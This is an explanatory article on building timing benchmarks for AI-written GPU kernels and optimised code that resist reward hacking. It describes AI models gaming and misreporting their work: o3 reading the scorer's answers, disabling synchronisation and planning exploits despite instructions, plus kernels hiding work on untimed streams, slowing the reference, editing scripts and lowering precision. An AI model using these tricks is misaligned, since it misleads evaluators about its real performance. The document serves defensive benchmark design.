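# Designing timing benchmarks for AI-written code that resist gaming

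## What a timing benchmark measures and where it can be gamed

A timing benchmark scores a program by its running time on set tasks, provided its output is correct. AI developers and outside evaluators use these benchmarks to measure how well a language model can make software faster, and some developers also train models on the score. The score stands in for what the designer wants, which is code that does the same work in less time. AI systems have repeatedly raised their scores without doing the work any faster, or without doing it at all. This is called gaming, or reward hacking in research papers.

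Most of the evidence comes from kernels, which are small programs that run in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that carries out thousands of small calculations at once. Large AI models spend most of their computing time in kernels, so faster kernels save money and electricity, but writing a fast one can take a specialist weeks. The problem also occurs outside GPU programming. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes models exploiting the test machinery of GSO, a benchmark of realistic code-optimisation tasks.

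### One task from prompt to score

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning. One hundred are single operations such as matrix multiplication, another hundred chain several operations together, and fifty are whole neural networks.

For example, a language model may receive a short PyTorch program that multiplies two matrices, with an instruction to write a faster version using its own kernels. The supplied program is the reference, which defines the correct output and need not be fast. The model's answer is the candidate. The benchmark's code, called the harness, then generates random matrices of a fixed size, runs both programs on them and compares the results.

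That comparison is the correctness gate, and a candidate that fails it gets no credit for speed. KernelBench's gate uses five sets of random inputs. It has to allow small differences in output, because computers round decimal numbers and a faster kernel may add them in an order that rounds differently. The post introducing the benchmark, Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, gives the permitted difference as 0.01 in both absolute and relative terms and describes it as generous. No finite set of inputs can prove two programs equivalent, but Ouyang and colleagues had some reason to stop at five. They tested 100 generated kernels on both five and 100 inputs. The 50 that passed all five also passed all 100, and the 19 that gave wrong values failed every time. This suggests that five inputs are enough to catch ordinary mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence that they would catch a kernel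 built to pass those five trials.

When the main program calls a GPU kernel, it only adds the job to a queue, and the call returns at once, often before the GPU has started. Timing the call alone would measure only how long it took to queue the job. To time the kernel itself, the harness can make the main program wait until the GPU has finished (synchronisation). It can also put a marker in the queue before and after the kernel, and the GPU records the time as it reaches each one. KernelBench uses markers. Both methods can miss work that runs somewhere the harness isn't tracking.

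The first few runs of a program are usually slow because the machine has to load code and reserve memory. KernelBench therefore gives each program three untimed warm-up runs, then times 100 runs and takes the mean. Ouyang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of those times stayed below 3% of the mean.

Speedup is the baseline time divided by the candidate's time, so if the baseline takes 2 milliseconds and the candidate takes 1, the speedup is 2×. KernelBench times the reference itself as the baseline, either in PyTorch's default mode or after PyTorch's compiler has optimised it. Other benchmarks use separate programs for the reference and the baseline. For example, *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 235 kernel tasks from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses a readable reference to define the correct answer and a faster program to set the baseline.

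To turn 250 speedups into one score, KernelBench uses a metric called fast_p, the share of tasks whose candidate is correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\text{correct}_i \land \text{speedup}_i > p)$$

Here N is the number of tasks, and the term inside the sum equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are four tasks. Three candidates are correct, with speedups of 0.5×, 1.2× and 3×, and the fourth runs at 10× but gives a wrong answer. The wrong candidate never counts, so fast_0 is 75%, fast_1 is 50% and fast_2 is 25%. When Ouyang and colleagues ran the benchmark in early 2025, models given one attempt per task beat default PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average.

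### Four points of attack

A candidate scores well if its measured time is short, the baseline's time is long, it passes the correctness check, and the test inputs happen to suit it. Each of these can be true without the code being any faster.

The most direct target for gaming is the candidate's measured time. A GPU can run several queues at once, and KernelBench placed its timing markers only in the main one. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a project that trained a model to write kernels by rewarding it for speed. In its first version, 82 of the 250 generated programs moved work to other queues, where it was not timed, and the resulting overall speedup of 18× was largely fictitious. A harness includes this work in the measured time by waiting for every queue to empty before it stops the clock. Other candidates compute the answer once, during the correctness check, and return the stored copy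 in the timed runs. Lin and colleagues counter that by copying the inputs to new memory addresses before each run, so that the candidate cannot look up a stored answer by its input's address.

Speedup is a ratio, so a slower baseline raises it just as a faster candidate does. A candidate that shares a process with the baseline may be able to slow it down, and the defence is to time the baseline separately, before the candidate runs. The baseline can also be slow without any tampering. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that the standard KernelBench baseline leaves off a fast matrix multiplication mode that is available on recent NVIDIA chips and can be turned on with a single setting.

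The gate fails when it accepts output that the candidate did not properly compute. Wafer, a company that builds a kernel-writing agent, describes a kernel with an apparent 104× speedup in its *Case Study* (2026). The kernel was reading garbage from memory, and it passed every check until the team added one for determinism, which requires the same input to give the same output each time.

A candidate can game a benchmark if it can produce the correct outputs for the test inputs without solving the general problem. One KernelBench task is ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The test values were all positive, so the correct output was the same as the input. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, wrote a kernel that checked for the shape of the test data and returned the data unchanged, and Zhang and colleagues recorded a speedup of 374×. Their remedy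 is to use hidden test inputs that the candidate's author could not see or infer. Flipping the sign of the test values is enough to expose this kernel.

Defences can be grouped in the same way. To protect the measured time, the designer keeps the clock and the test code out of the candidate's reach and confirms that the timed run did the work. The baseline needs to be a strong program, fixed in advance. Hidden inputs strengthen both the gate and the choice of tests. A calculated lower bound on running time can expose a false candidate time however it was produced, because a legitimate candidate should not be able to beat the bound, but it doesn't protect against a slow baseline.

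### METR's findings on o3

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documented several of these attacks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). Most of its examples come from OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel to compute prefix sums, the running totals of a list of numbers. Its code searched the running program for the answer the scoring code had already computed and returned it. It also disabled synchronisation, so the timer stopped without waiting for the GPU, and the kernel appeared perfectly correct and almost infinitely fast. Running the candidate code in a separate process that cannot access the answer or the timer prevents both attacks.

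In another case, o3 returned an object that compared as equal to anything, so it passed the correctness gate with almost no computation. A harness can prevent this by accepting only ordinary arrays of numbers as output, a rule Lin and colleagues later added to theirs.

The most instructive case comes from *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, which presents seven machine-learning engineering tasks that they also gave to 61 human experts. One task supplies a script that fine-tunes a language model, meaning it trains an existing model further on new data. The goal is to make the script run faster while leaving the resulting weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, essentially the same. The harness timed the script and measured how far its weights were from the reference weights. It didn't check that the script had trained the model, so a script that copied the reference weights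 passed without tampering with the harness. Rerunning the script on hidden training data would catch this, provided the script couldn't access the matching reference weights.

METR used this task to test whether clearer instructions would reduce gaming, with 20 runs for each wording. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results. o3 planned to game the task in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended. Twenty runs per wording are too few to make much of the difference between 80% and 95%, but they are enough to show that instructions did not remove the need for a sound harness. Misunderstanding does not explain the gaming well either. After one such plan, METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed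 the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time.

METR found gaming in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, including every run of one task. METR suggested that showing the model the whole scoring function made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try, though the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different.

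The 30% figure counts attempts at gaming, many of which failed, and only two of the seven RE-Bench tasks (the fine-tuning script and a kernel) are about running time. METR also thought it might have missed a significant number of cases. The figure comes from an early version of o3, so it is best treated as a historical result, but evaluators were still finding gaming in 2026, when Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of the submissions from their own kernel-writing agent.

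### Gaming, overfitting and measurement error

Deliberate gaming, overfitting and measurement error can each inflate a score, so an inflated score does not prove that a model cheated. A remedy for one of these causes may not fix the others.

Intent is difficult to establish in a language model, so some auditors judge by actions. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only when the agent carries out the action and its commands show the purpose, such as by editing the code that collects the measurements. The agent's stated reasoning can support a finding but isn't required, because models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning. Attempts that were blocked or that the agent later reversed count, but eleven borderline cases did not. Wafer's garbage-reading kernel would be hard to classify under this rule. The company describes it as reward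 hacking, but a kernel that reads the wrong memory may just have a bug. For actual gaming, the remedy is to block the exploit and discard the score.

An agent can overfit to a benchmark without exploiting a flaw in it. The agent writes a version, sees its public score, keeps the best version so far and tries again, perhaps a hundred times. The best score then reflects partly the quality of the program and partly how well it suits those particular inputs or how lucky its timing run was. Suppose a harness timed each candidate once, with random variation of 3%. The luckiest of a hundred identical candidates would appear to take 7 or 8% less time than it really does. Scoring the final candidate on inputs and timings that played no part in choosing it removes this bias.

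Published rates of cheating sometimes include innocent overfitting. *SpecBench* (2026) labels an optimisation as reward hacking when it improves the public score without improving a private one. This definition is easy to apply, but it does not distinguish overfitting from deliberate exploits, so the resulting rates are not comparable with a count like OWE-Bench's.

Measurement error can arise even with an honest candidate and a single attempt. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that dozens of the original tasks finished within microseconds on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. At that scale, the fixed time needed to launch a kernel can far exceed the time needed to run it, so the measured speedup is a poor guide to the quality of the code. The lab enlarged the inputs in response. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes a similar clean-up, in which METR removed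 or rewrote weak tasks and replaced KernelBench's timing routine with a standard one. Such errors can lower a score as well as raise it, but they inflate results when a benchmark reports the best of several attempts, because that favors attempts whose errors raised the score.

The importance of each cause varies by task. Zhang and colleagues measured GPT-5.5 on KernelBench's chained operations and got an average speedup of 1.67× under the standard procedure. Switching on the fast mode in the baseline reduced that to 0.88×, which is slower than PyTorch, and adding hidden inputs reduced it further to 0.85×. Most of the inflation on those tasks came from a weak baseline that no candidate had tampered with, so a search for cheating would not have removed it. Hidden inputs had a larger effect on the single operations, where they cut the average from 1.37× to 1.17× before any change to the baseline.

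For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, argues against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. It asks anyone who publishes a rate to state what counted as an exploit, how many independent runs there were, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, and whether the behaviour continued after the loophole was closed.

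## Choosing and fixing the baseline

A designer can choose among five kinds of baseline, and the same candidate may look impressive against one and useless against another.

| Baseline | What a speedup above 1× means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reference | The candidate beats code that nobody tried to make fast | It may be slow for trivial reasons |
| Reference with standard hardware settings on | The candidate beats what a user can get by changing a setting | Some settings also reduce precision |
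| Compiler output | The candidate beats automatic optimisation | It changes with the compiler version |
| Expert's patch | The candidate beats a specialist who worked on the same code | The expert may have stopped early, and the patch may be public |
| Best known program | The candidate sets a record | It keeps changing, and someone has to check it for gaming |

The plain reference takes no extra work, because every task already has one. Its author usually wrote it for clarity, so it may be slow for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports speedups between 409× and 1,958× over a PyTorch reference. Much of that range comes from variation in the reference's speed. On ten workloads with a batch size of one, the kernel's time varied by only about 3%, but the speedup varied from 409× to 689×.

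By default, PyTorch runs one operation at a time, which is called eager mode. Its compiler, torch.compile, can merge several operations into one kernel, which reduces memory reads and writes. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which describes a model trained to write kernels, notes that trivial changes may make code slightly faster than eager mode but typically do not beat compiled code.

Poddar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *KernelOPT*, measured how much the compiler contributes. Their system has a language model revise each kernel repeatedly, using measurements of where the kernel loses time, and they ran it on all 250 KernelBench tasks. The compiler alone beat eager mode by an average of 1.22× on single operations (Level 1), 1.56× on chained operations (Level 2) and 1.43× on whole networks (Level 3). Speedups over successive baselines multiply:

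$$\frac{T_{\text{eager}}}{T_{\text{candidate}}} = \frac{T_{\text{eager}}}{T_{\text{compiled}}} \times \frac{T_{\text{compiled}}}{T_{\text{candidate}}}$$

On Level 2, the system averaged a 1.79× speedup over eager mode, which is the compiler's 1.56× multiplied by a further 1.15×. Reporting only the 1.79× would credit the model with the 1.56× that any user could get by running the compiler.

A poor choice of compiler settings weakens the baseline. In its 2025 study of kernel writing, METR compared its agents with the fastest result from several compiler settings on each task. This gives the baseline an advantage similar to that of a candidate, which is often the best of several attempts. METR also warned that KernelBench's plain PyTorch references resemble the code of small research groups more than the heavily tuned code of large AI companies. Beating them is weak evidence that a model could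 improve the kernels that a large company already uses.

### The TF32 experiment

The hardware setting that matters most in KernelBench is TF32, a fast matrix multiplication mode on NVIDIA chips that the standard baseline leaves off. PyTorch's default number format, FP32, uses 23 bits for a number's digits, which gives about seven decimal digits. TF32 covers the same range but uses only 10 bits, or about three decimal digits. The lower precision lets the chip use its Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix at once. TF32 can make large multiplications up to eight times as fast. It also speeds up convolution, but not simpler operations such as ReLU.

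In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford tested how much leaving TF32 off inflates scores. They gave the KernelBench tasks to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot AI. Each model answered from a single prompt and could not run its code and revise it. The team drew five samples for each task, ran them on an NVIDIA H200 GPU and kept the fastest correct one.

They then scored the programs under four conditions, crossing two baselines (FP32 and TF32) with two correctness checks (the standard one and a hidden test suite). The programs were the same in all four conditions, so the differences in scores come from the scoring rules.

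GPT-5.5 had the best results, but its average speedup fell from 1.43× under the standard rules to 0.88× with both changes. The new baseline caused nearly all of the fall on Level 2. On Level 1, the average with both changes was 0.90×. No model averaged more than 1× on any level. GPT-5.5 still beat the TF32 baseline on 53% of tasks, so an average below 1× doesn't mean its kernels were useless.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many tasks each change affected. A task counted as affected by the baseline change if at least one model's speedup fell by half or more, and as affected by the hidden tests if they rejected at least one kernel that had passed the standard check. Of the 250 tasks, the baseline change alone affected 53, the hidden tests alone affected 29, and both affected 6. Because the overlap is so small, a designer who makes only one of these corrections will leave most of the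 other problem in place.

The TF32 baseline is somewhat unfair to the candidates. The models were given a program in ordinary FP32, and any model that kept that precision was timed against a less precise baseline. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this penalises models that use NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication, which is often a sensible choice, but they regard the penalty as an intended feature of a realistic benchmark. That is reasonable if users would accept TF32, but the models should then be told that TF32 is allowed.

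A second test avoided much of this problem by using BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default. The prompt told the models to optimise for that format. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63× on Level 2, compared with 0.85× against the TF32 baseline with the same hidden tests. This suggests that the model can beat a baseline that already uses Tensor Cores. However, the two averages cover slightly different tasks, because they include only correct programs, and GPT-5.5 solved 84.5% of Level 2 tasks in BF16 but 99% in FP32.

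Zhang and colleagues attribute the BF16 gain to faster multiplication. BF16 halves the multiplication time, so merging the other operations saves a larger share of the total. In their example, a multiplication precedes four simpler operations. GPT-5.5 merged those four and scored 0.21× against the TF32 baseline and 1.70× in BF16. The paper's own estimates do not fully support the explanation. They put the multiplication at 0.8 milliseconds in TF32 and 0.4 in BF16, and the remaining operations at 0.15 in either format. Removing all of that 0.15 would give at most 1.19× in TF32 and 1.38× in BF16, below the measured 1.70×. A kernel that multiplied in full FP32 while the baseline used TF32 could explain the 0.21×. If so, part of the overall fall to 0.88× reflects a mismatch in precision rather than poor kernels.

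The safest procedure is to choose the precision first, state it in the task and apply it to both programs. *Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) does this when it compares compiled code with eager mode. It runs both in FP32 at PyTorch's highest precision setting, so a speedup from lower precision cannot be credited to the compiler.

Poddar and colleagues had no such rule, and one part of their system warned the model against TF32 while another recommended it. The system beat the compiler by more than 3% on 70 tasks, but on 17 of those the winning code used lower precision or left the precision to a default setting. When they counted those 17 as 1×, the average speedup over compiled code fell from 1.40× to 1.14× on Level 1, from 1.15× to 1.07× on Level 2 and from 1.07× to 1.04× on Level 3. Precision may not explain the whole drop, since some of those kernels also used better algorithms.

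### Why the experiment did not use a compiler, and what newer systems achieve

Zhang and colleagues kept eager mode as their baseline because compilation fails on some programs, KernelBench's standard evaluation uses eager mode, and they wanted to test whether models can beat ordinary PyTorch before testing them against its compiler. They expected a compiled baseline to lower the scores further on Levels 2 and 3.

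The second and third reasons make sense for a study meant to correct an existing benchmark, but they matter less for someone designing a new one. The risk of failed compilation also seems manageable on these tasks, since Poddar and colleagues obtained times for both eager and compiled code on 238 of the 250. A designer can use compiled code where it works and list the tasks where it doesn't.

The models that Zhang and colleagues tested in May 2026 could not run or revise their code. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.58×, 0.57× and 0.77× on the test's three levels. Systems that run and revise their code have since done better. In September 2026, Poddar and colleagues reported 1.40×, 1.15× and 1.07× over compiled code, using the same model, the same type of GPU and a search that took about 1,100 GPU-hours in total.

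Those averages are not directly comparable. Poddar and colleagues scored a task as 1× when their system failed to improve it, because they assumed a user would keep the original code, while Zhang and colleagues included correct kernels that were slower than the baseline. Poddar and colleagues also allowed the changes in precision described above. The median speedup was only 1.01× on Level 1 and 1.00× on the other two levels, and a few very large gains raised the averages. The largest was 88.63×, on a task that multiplies by a diagonal matrix. Such a matrix is zero everywhere off its diagonal, so the system replaced the full multiplication with a scaling of each row. The algorithm did improve, but the gain was so large partly because the baseline spent most of its time multiplying by zero.

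### Stored and live baseline times

Once designers have chosen a baseline program, they can either time it once and store the result, or time it again beside each candidate. Storing the time avoids rerunning the baseline, and a candidate that cannot write to the file cannot change the stored time. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, stores a baseline time with each test case.

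A stored baseline time may become wrong because the machine's speed can change. Suppose the stored baseline is 10 milliseconds, and a software update then makes the machine 15% faster. The same program now takes about 8.7 milliseconds. If a model submits the original code unchanged, the harness divides 10 by 8.7 and reports a speedup of 1.15×. A slower machine can hide a real improvement. If the machine drops to 85% of its former speed, a candidate that is 1.10× as fast as the baseline will score about 0.94×.

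Live timing removes this drift when the drift affects both programs equally. In the example, the baseline and the unchanged candidate would both take 8.7 milliseconds, so the speedup would be 1×. Live timing uses extra machine time, which can be large if the baseline is hundreds of times slower than the candidate.

Some changes in test conditions affect the baseline and the candidate unequally. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark for optimising whole applications, reports a submission whose recorded speedup fell from 63.36× to 19.73× in a later run with new input values and a different allocation of computing resources. Most of the difference came from the candidate's time, so remeasuring only the baseline would not have corrected it.

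Live timing also lets the candidate interfere with the baseline. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to look for weaknesses in KernelBench's harness. On one task, an agent's code found the reference program in the memory they shared and made it do unnecessary work before every timed call. The harness reported a speedup of 93,862×, nearly all of it from slowing the reference. Agents that could read the harness's code carried out this attack twice, while none of the 49 attempts without that access did so. But an agent could get the same idea from the formula for speedup, as Zhong and colleagues point out, so keeping the harness secret is a weak defence.

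### Freezing and separating the baseline

The remedy is to freeze everything that affects the baseline's time and to run the baseline where the candidate cannot access it. This means freezing the baseline's code, inputs and software versions, including those of the compiler, libraries and graphics driver. A container, which packages a program with its libraries, can fix most of these versions. The graphics driver is normally installed on the host machine, so the designer has to record its version separately.

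*FrontierRefactor* (2026), a benchmark in which agents restructure existing code to make it faster, describes a way to check that the baseline code is still frozen. Before every trial, its harness computes the code's SHA-256 digest, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. This catches edits to files but would not catch the 93,862× attack, which changed the reference only in memory.

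To stop in-memory attacks, the harness should run the baseline and the candidate in separate processes on the same machine. The operating system normally prevents one process from changing another's memory, especially if the candidate runs with restricted permissions. FrontierRefactor isolates its processes this way and alternates baseline and candidate runs on identical inputs, so that both run at similar temperatures and processor speeds.

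Separate processes still share the hardware, so a candidate could leave a job running on the GPU and slow the next baseline run. The harness should end every process the candidate started and wait for the GPU to become idle before it times the baseline again.

The harness should also supply the inputs itself. Poddar and colleagues timed eager, compiled and candidate programs in separate processes, but each program used its own input generator. A candidate might therefore receive easier inputs than the baseline, by accident or by design. They propose retiming the winning programs on shared inputs in future work.

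Both programs need the same timing method too. *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena* (2026), from the chip maker AMD, describes a harness that runs the same timing command on the original and modified code. For some tasks, that command records a series of kernel launches and replays them as a group, which removes most of the overhead of launching each one. If the recording fails, the command times ordinary launches instead. If only the baseline's recording failed, its time would include launch overhead that the candidate's did not, and the candidate would appear faster than it was. The harness therefore logs which method it used each time, and AMD advises treating a speedup from mixed methods as suspect.

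A stored time is still useful as a check on the live one. If a baseline that normally takes 10 milliseconds takes 12, the machine may have changed. If it takes several minutes, something has probably interfered with it. The designer can reject any run in which the live baseline differs from the stored time by more than a tolerance set in advance, such as 5%. This check would have exposed the 93,862× result.

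A harness that isolates code too strictly can reject honest work. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent write defences against each attack, including running the reference and the candidate in separate processes. They tested the defences by checking that the reference solution still passed. That solution never used PyTorch's standard function for loading custom GPU code, so it passed even though one defence had blocked that function. Another defence, which isolated each trial, broke candidates that called NVIDIA's matrix library directly.

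With both defences in place, the final harness rejected every honest solution in the team's test. After the team relaxed both defences, the harness accepted 98% of the honest solutions by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% of those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and the known attacks still failed. Designers should therefore test isolation on honest solutions written in several different ways, as well as on the reference.

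### Using an expert's patch as the target

For tasks based on real software, the designer can use an improvement a human developer has already made. In *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) searched the histories of ten open-source projects for changes that made the code faster, and built 102 tasks from them. The model receives the code as it was before the change, along with a test that it must make run faster. It succeeds if its version passes the correctness checks and reaches at least 95% of the speed of the developer's version.

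Suppose the original code takes 10 seconds and the expert's version takes 2, a speedup of 5×. A candidate passes if it takes no more than about 2.1 seconds, a speedup of 4.75×. A candidate that takes 4 seconds fails, even though it is 2.5× as fast as the original.

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) uses 498 similar tasks but gives partial credit. It divides the model's speedup by the expert's, so if the expert achieved 5× and the model 1.2×, the score is 1.2/5, or 0.24. If the model submits nothing or breaks a test, it gets the score for leaving the code unchanged, which here is 1/5, or 0.20.

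The running time of the original code cancels out of this ratio:

$$\frac{T_{\text{original}}/T_{\text{candidate}}}{T_{\text{original}}/T_{\text{expert}}} = \frac{T_{\text{expert}}}{T_{\text{candidate}}}$$

The expert's version is the real baseline for any candidate that passes the tests. Slowing the original does not help the candidate as long as the candidate's and the expert's speedups use the same measurement of the original, so the harness has to protect the expert's version instead.

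Shetty and colleagues set their target relative to an expert's code partly because raw speedups varied across three machines of different sizes. The share of tasks that met the 95% target did not change, provided each task had enough computing resources, because the expert's code ran on the same machine as the AI's. This works only if the expert's improvements also carry over between machines, and some do not when other researchers rerun them on different processors.

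A pass mark and a ratio can give very different impressions of the same model. When Ma and colleagues released their benchmark, GPT-5 beat the expert on 46% of tasks but scored only 0.15× overall, because their averaging method heavily weights the tasks where a model does worst. They preferred a ratio because a percentage of tasks solved leaves little room to compare models once most of them pass, whereas a ratio can keep rising after a model has overtaken the expert.

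Experts do not always find the best solution. In one GSO task, the human developer added a simple check to some image-reading code. OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote the code to read only the information it needed, so its running time grew linearly with input size instead of quadratically. Expert patches from public projects may also appear in a model's training data, so a model could match the target by recalling the patch. Shetty and colleagues argue that a model that substantially outperforms the expert has probably done more than recall the patch.

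### Raising a baseline without losing old scores

A baseline that was demanding when a benchmark came out may become too easy. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined ten public submissions to GSO and SWE-fficiency. The expert patches for 450 tasks still gave a valid improvement when replayed, and at least one submission matched or beat the expert on 384 of those tasks. No single submission did this on all 384, and taking the best of ten favours lucky timings. Even so, Chen and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks may need stronger targets to separate the best systems.

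The designer can replace the expert's patch with the best known program as the speed target, but should first review that program for gaming. If it skips some of the work, candidates that do all of it may be unable to match its speed. The reference should stay the same so that changing the speed target does not change what counts as a correct answer.

A designer should also make the baseline faster when ordinary users can get a faster program with almost no effort, as they can with TF32. Software updates may justify measuring the baseline again. Gao and colleagues tie their stored times to a particular release of Huawei's software and plan a tool to remeasure them for later releases.

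Each new baseline needs a version number, and each published score should state which version it used. If the machine, the inputs and the candidate's time stay the same, old scores are easy to convert:

$$\text{new speedup} = \text{old speedup} \times \frac{T_{\text{new baseline}}}{T_{\text{old baseline}}}$$

If the baseline drops from 10 milliseconds to 6, an old speedup of 2× becomes 1.2×, and an old speedup of 1.5× becomes 0.9×, so the second candidate no longer counts as an improvement. Readers therefore need the times for each task to convert a share-of-tasks score such as fast_1 to the new baseline. Designers should publish those times along with the summary score.

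Changes to the tasks are harder to handle. When the Scaling Intelligence Lab revised KernelBench, it resized many of the Level 1 and Level 2 inputs so that each task would take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100. No formula can convert the old scores, because a kernel that is fast on small inputs may be slow on large ones. The designer has to rerun the old candidates on the new tasks or start a separate series of scores.

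Zhang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by keeping the models' original programs and scoring them under both the old and the new rules. Any designer who saves past candidates can do the same and publish both sets of scores. The baseline should change only between rounds of evaluation. If a developer is using the score to train a model, raising the baseline partway through would lower the reward for identical code, and the training record would show a false decline in performance.

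## Keeping the timer and the test code out of the program's reach

A good baseline is no use if the candidate can tamper with the measurement. The candidate usually runs on the same machine as the timer, and often in the same process, so the designer has to limit what the candidate can change while it runs.

NVIDIA learned how often this matters when it used AI agents to write fast programs for the SOL-ExecBench baselines. In March 2026, Lin and colleagues sorted the exploits in the 589 submissions they had flagged, 14.5% of the total, into three families. (A stream, in the table, is NVIDIA's name for a GPU queue.)

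| Family | What the candidate does | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | Moves work to an extra thread or stream | Count the threads and ban extra streams |
| | Starts a parallel task through PyTorch | A model judge reads the code |
| Cached state | Returns a stored answer | Copy the inputs to new addresses |
| | Returns an object that computes only when compared | Accept only ordinary arrays |
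| | Computes only until it has passed a check | Repeat the check on new random inputs |
| Altered environment | Replaces a timing function | Compare the function's memory address before and after the run |
| | Computes in lower precision than the task asks for | Tighten the permitted error |

Of all submissions, 3.3% replaced timing functions and 2.5% hid work on extra streams. Together, these make up about two-fifths of the submissions flagged. The most common exploit, at 6.4%, was lower precision, which doesn't tamper with the timer, so only the correctness gate can catch it. The 14.5% of submissions flagged does not include any exploits that got past all the checks.

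### Read-only files

The crudest attack is to edit the benchmark script. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an agent that had to make a matrix multiplication program four times as fast. The agent cut the script's timed repeats from ten to two, added 50 milliseconds to the baseline and made only a superficial change to the program. The script reported a 5.1× speedup, of which 4.7× came from the edits. If those factors multiply, the program itself was only about 1.09× as fast as before.

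Most of the inflation probably came from the added constant, because taking fewer repeats makes a median noisier without consistently lowering it. Adding 50 milliseconds to a baseline of 13.5 milliseconds would alone multiply the speedup by 4.7. Thaman calls the example a synthetic reconstruction of a pattern that recurred across runs, so its figures illustrate the attack rather than record a particular run.

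The designer can mount the harness's files as read-only, so the operating system refuses any attempt to change them. Thaman's hardened environment gives the agent a read-only folder of inputs, a folder for its answer and a scratch folder that the grader ignores. The grader runs outside that environment, takes its own timings and gives no credit for any that the agent reports.

Thaman compared this environment with an ordinary one on 13 models. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The most effective single measure was protecting the grader and its files, which cut the exploit rate to 3.8%. Removing files that could reveal the answers cut it to 4.1%. But only one of the four groups of tasks was about speed, and none of the models was newer than 2025, so the 0.8% is a poor guide to the exploit rate in a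 timing benchmark today.

Read-only permissions protect only the copy of the harness on disk. Once Python has loaded the harness into memory, any code in the same process can replace its functions there.

### A fresh process for each candidate

A harness that tests many candidates in one process lets each of them affect the next. Lin and colleagues compile and run every candidate in its own process, with a 300-second limit in case it hangs. They prepare the reference's outputs and times elsewhere and send them to that process.

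Running the candidate in the same process as the reference is risky even if the candidate never touches the timer. The Scaling Intelligence Lab found kernels that did nothing and still passed, because the harness read their output from the same memory the reference had just used, which still held the correct answer.

Some settings, including the TF32 switch, also apply to a whole process. A candidate that turns TF32 off can slow a baseline that depends on it. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a harness that records these settings and restores the required ones before timing the reference. Its prompt also discourages such tricks, but the harness does not rely on the prompt for enforcement. That is sensible, because METR's instructions did little to stop o3 from gaming the fine-tuning task.

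The new process has to start before the harness loads the candidate, because Python runs a file's code as it loads the file. GPU MODE's *PyGPUBench*, a library for timing kernels that may be written to cheat, therefore takes the candidate's name instead of the loaded function, and the test script never imports the candidate.

### The problem with very short kernels

For a program that runs for several seconds, the designer can put the clock in a separate harness process, which sends the input, waits for the complete answer and records how long it took. The program cannot reach the clock, and the measured time includes work on every thread and stream that contributed to the answer.

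Timing from a separate process doesn't work for a kernel that takes 20 microseconds. Passing messages between processes can take as long as the kernel does, so much of the measured time would be messaging overhead. The GPU's own timing markers, called events, avoid that overhead, but the process that launches the kernel has to record them, so the timer and the candidate must share a process and can't be fully separated.

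*PyGPUBench* runs the timer in the same process as the candidate but makes the timer harder to attack. The timing loop is compiled C++ code, which the candidate cannot inspect or replace with ordinary Python commands. The library also treats everything in Python as untrusted once the candidate has started. It writes the results to a temporary file, whose name it removes from the disk before calling the candidate, so the candidate cannot open the file by name. The original process, which never loaded the candidate, reads the results afterwards.

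The library also tries to stop a candidate from starting early or finishing late. It keeps the test inputs in GPU memory that PyTorch doesn't track and copies them into place just before launching the kernel. That copy would leave the data in the GPU's cache, a small store of fast memory, and make the kernel look faster than it is. The library therefore clears the cache before the launch, but this leaves a short gap when the candidate could secretly start work. To guard against that, the library leaves slightly under 1% of the input values wrong until it has cleared the cache, so a candidate that reads the data too soon will probably get the wrong answer.

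When the kernel ends, the library immediately checks the output in random order, so a candidate that fills in the last part late risks being caught. The checking code may start loading data while the kernel is still finishing, which can slightly affect the measured time.

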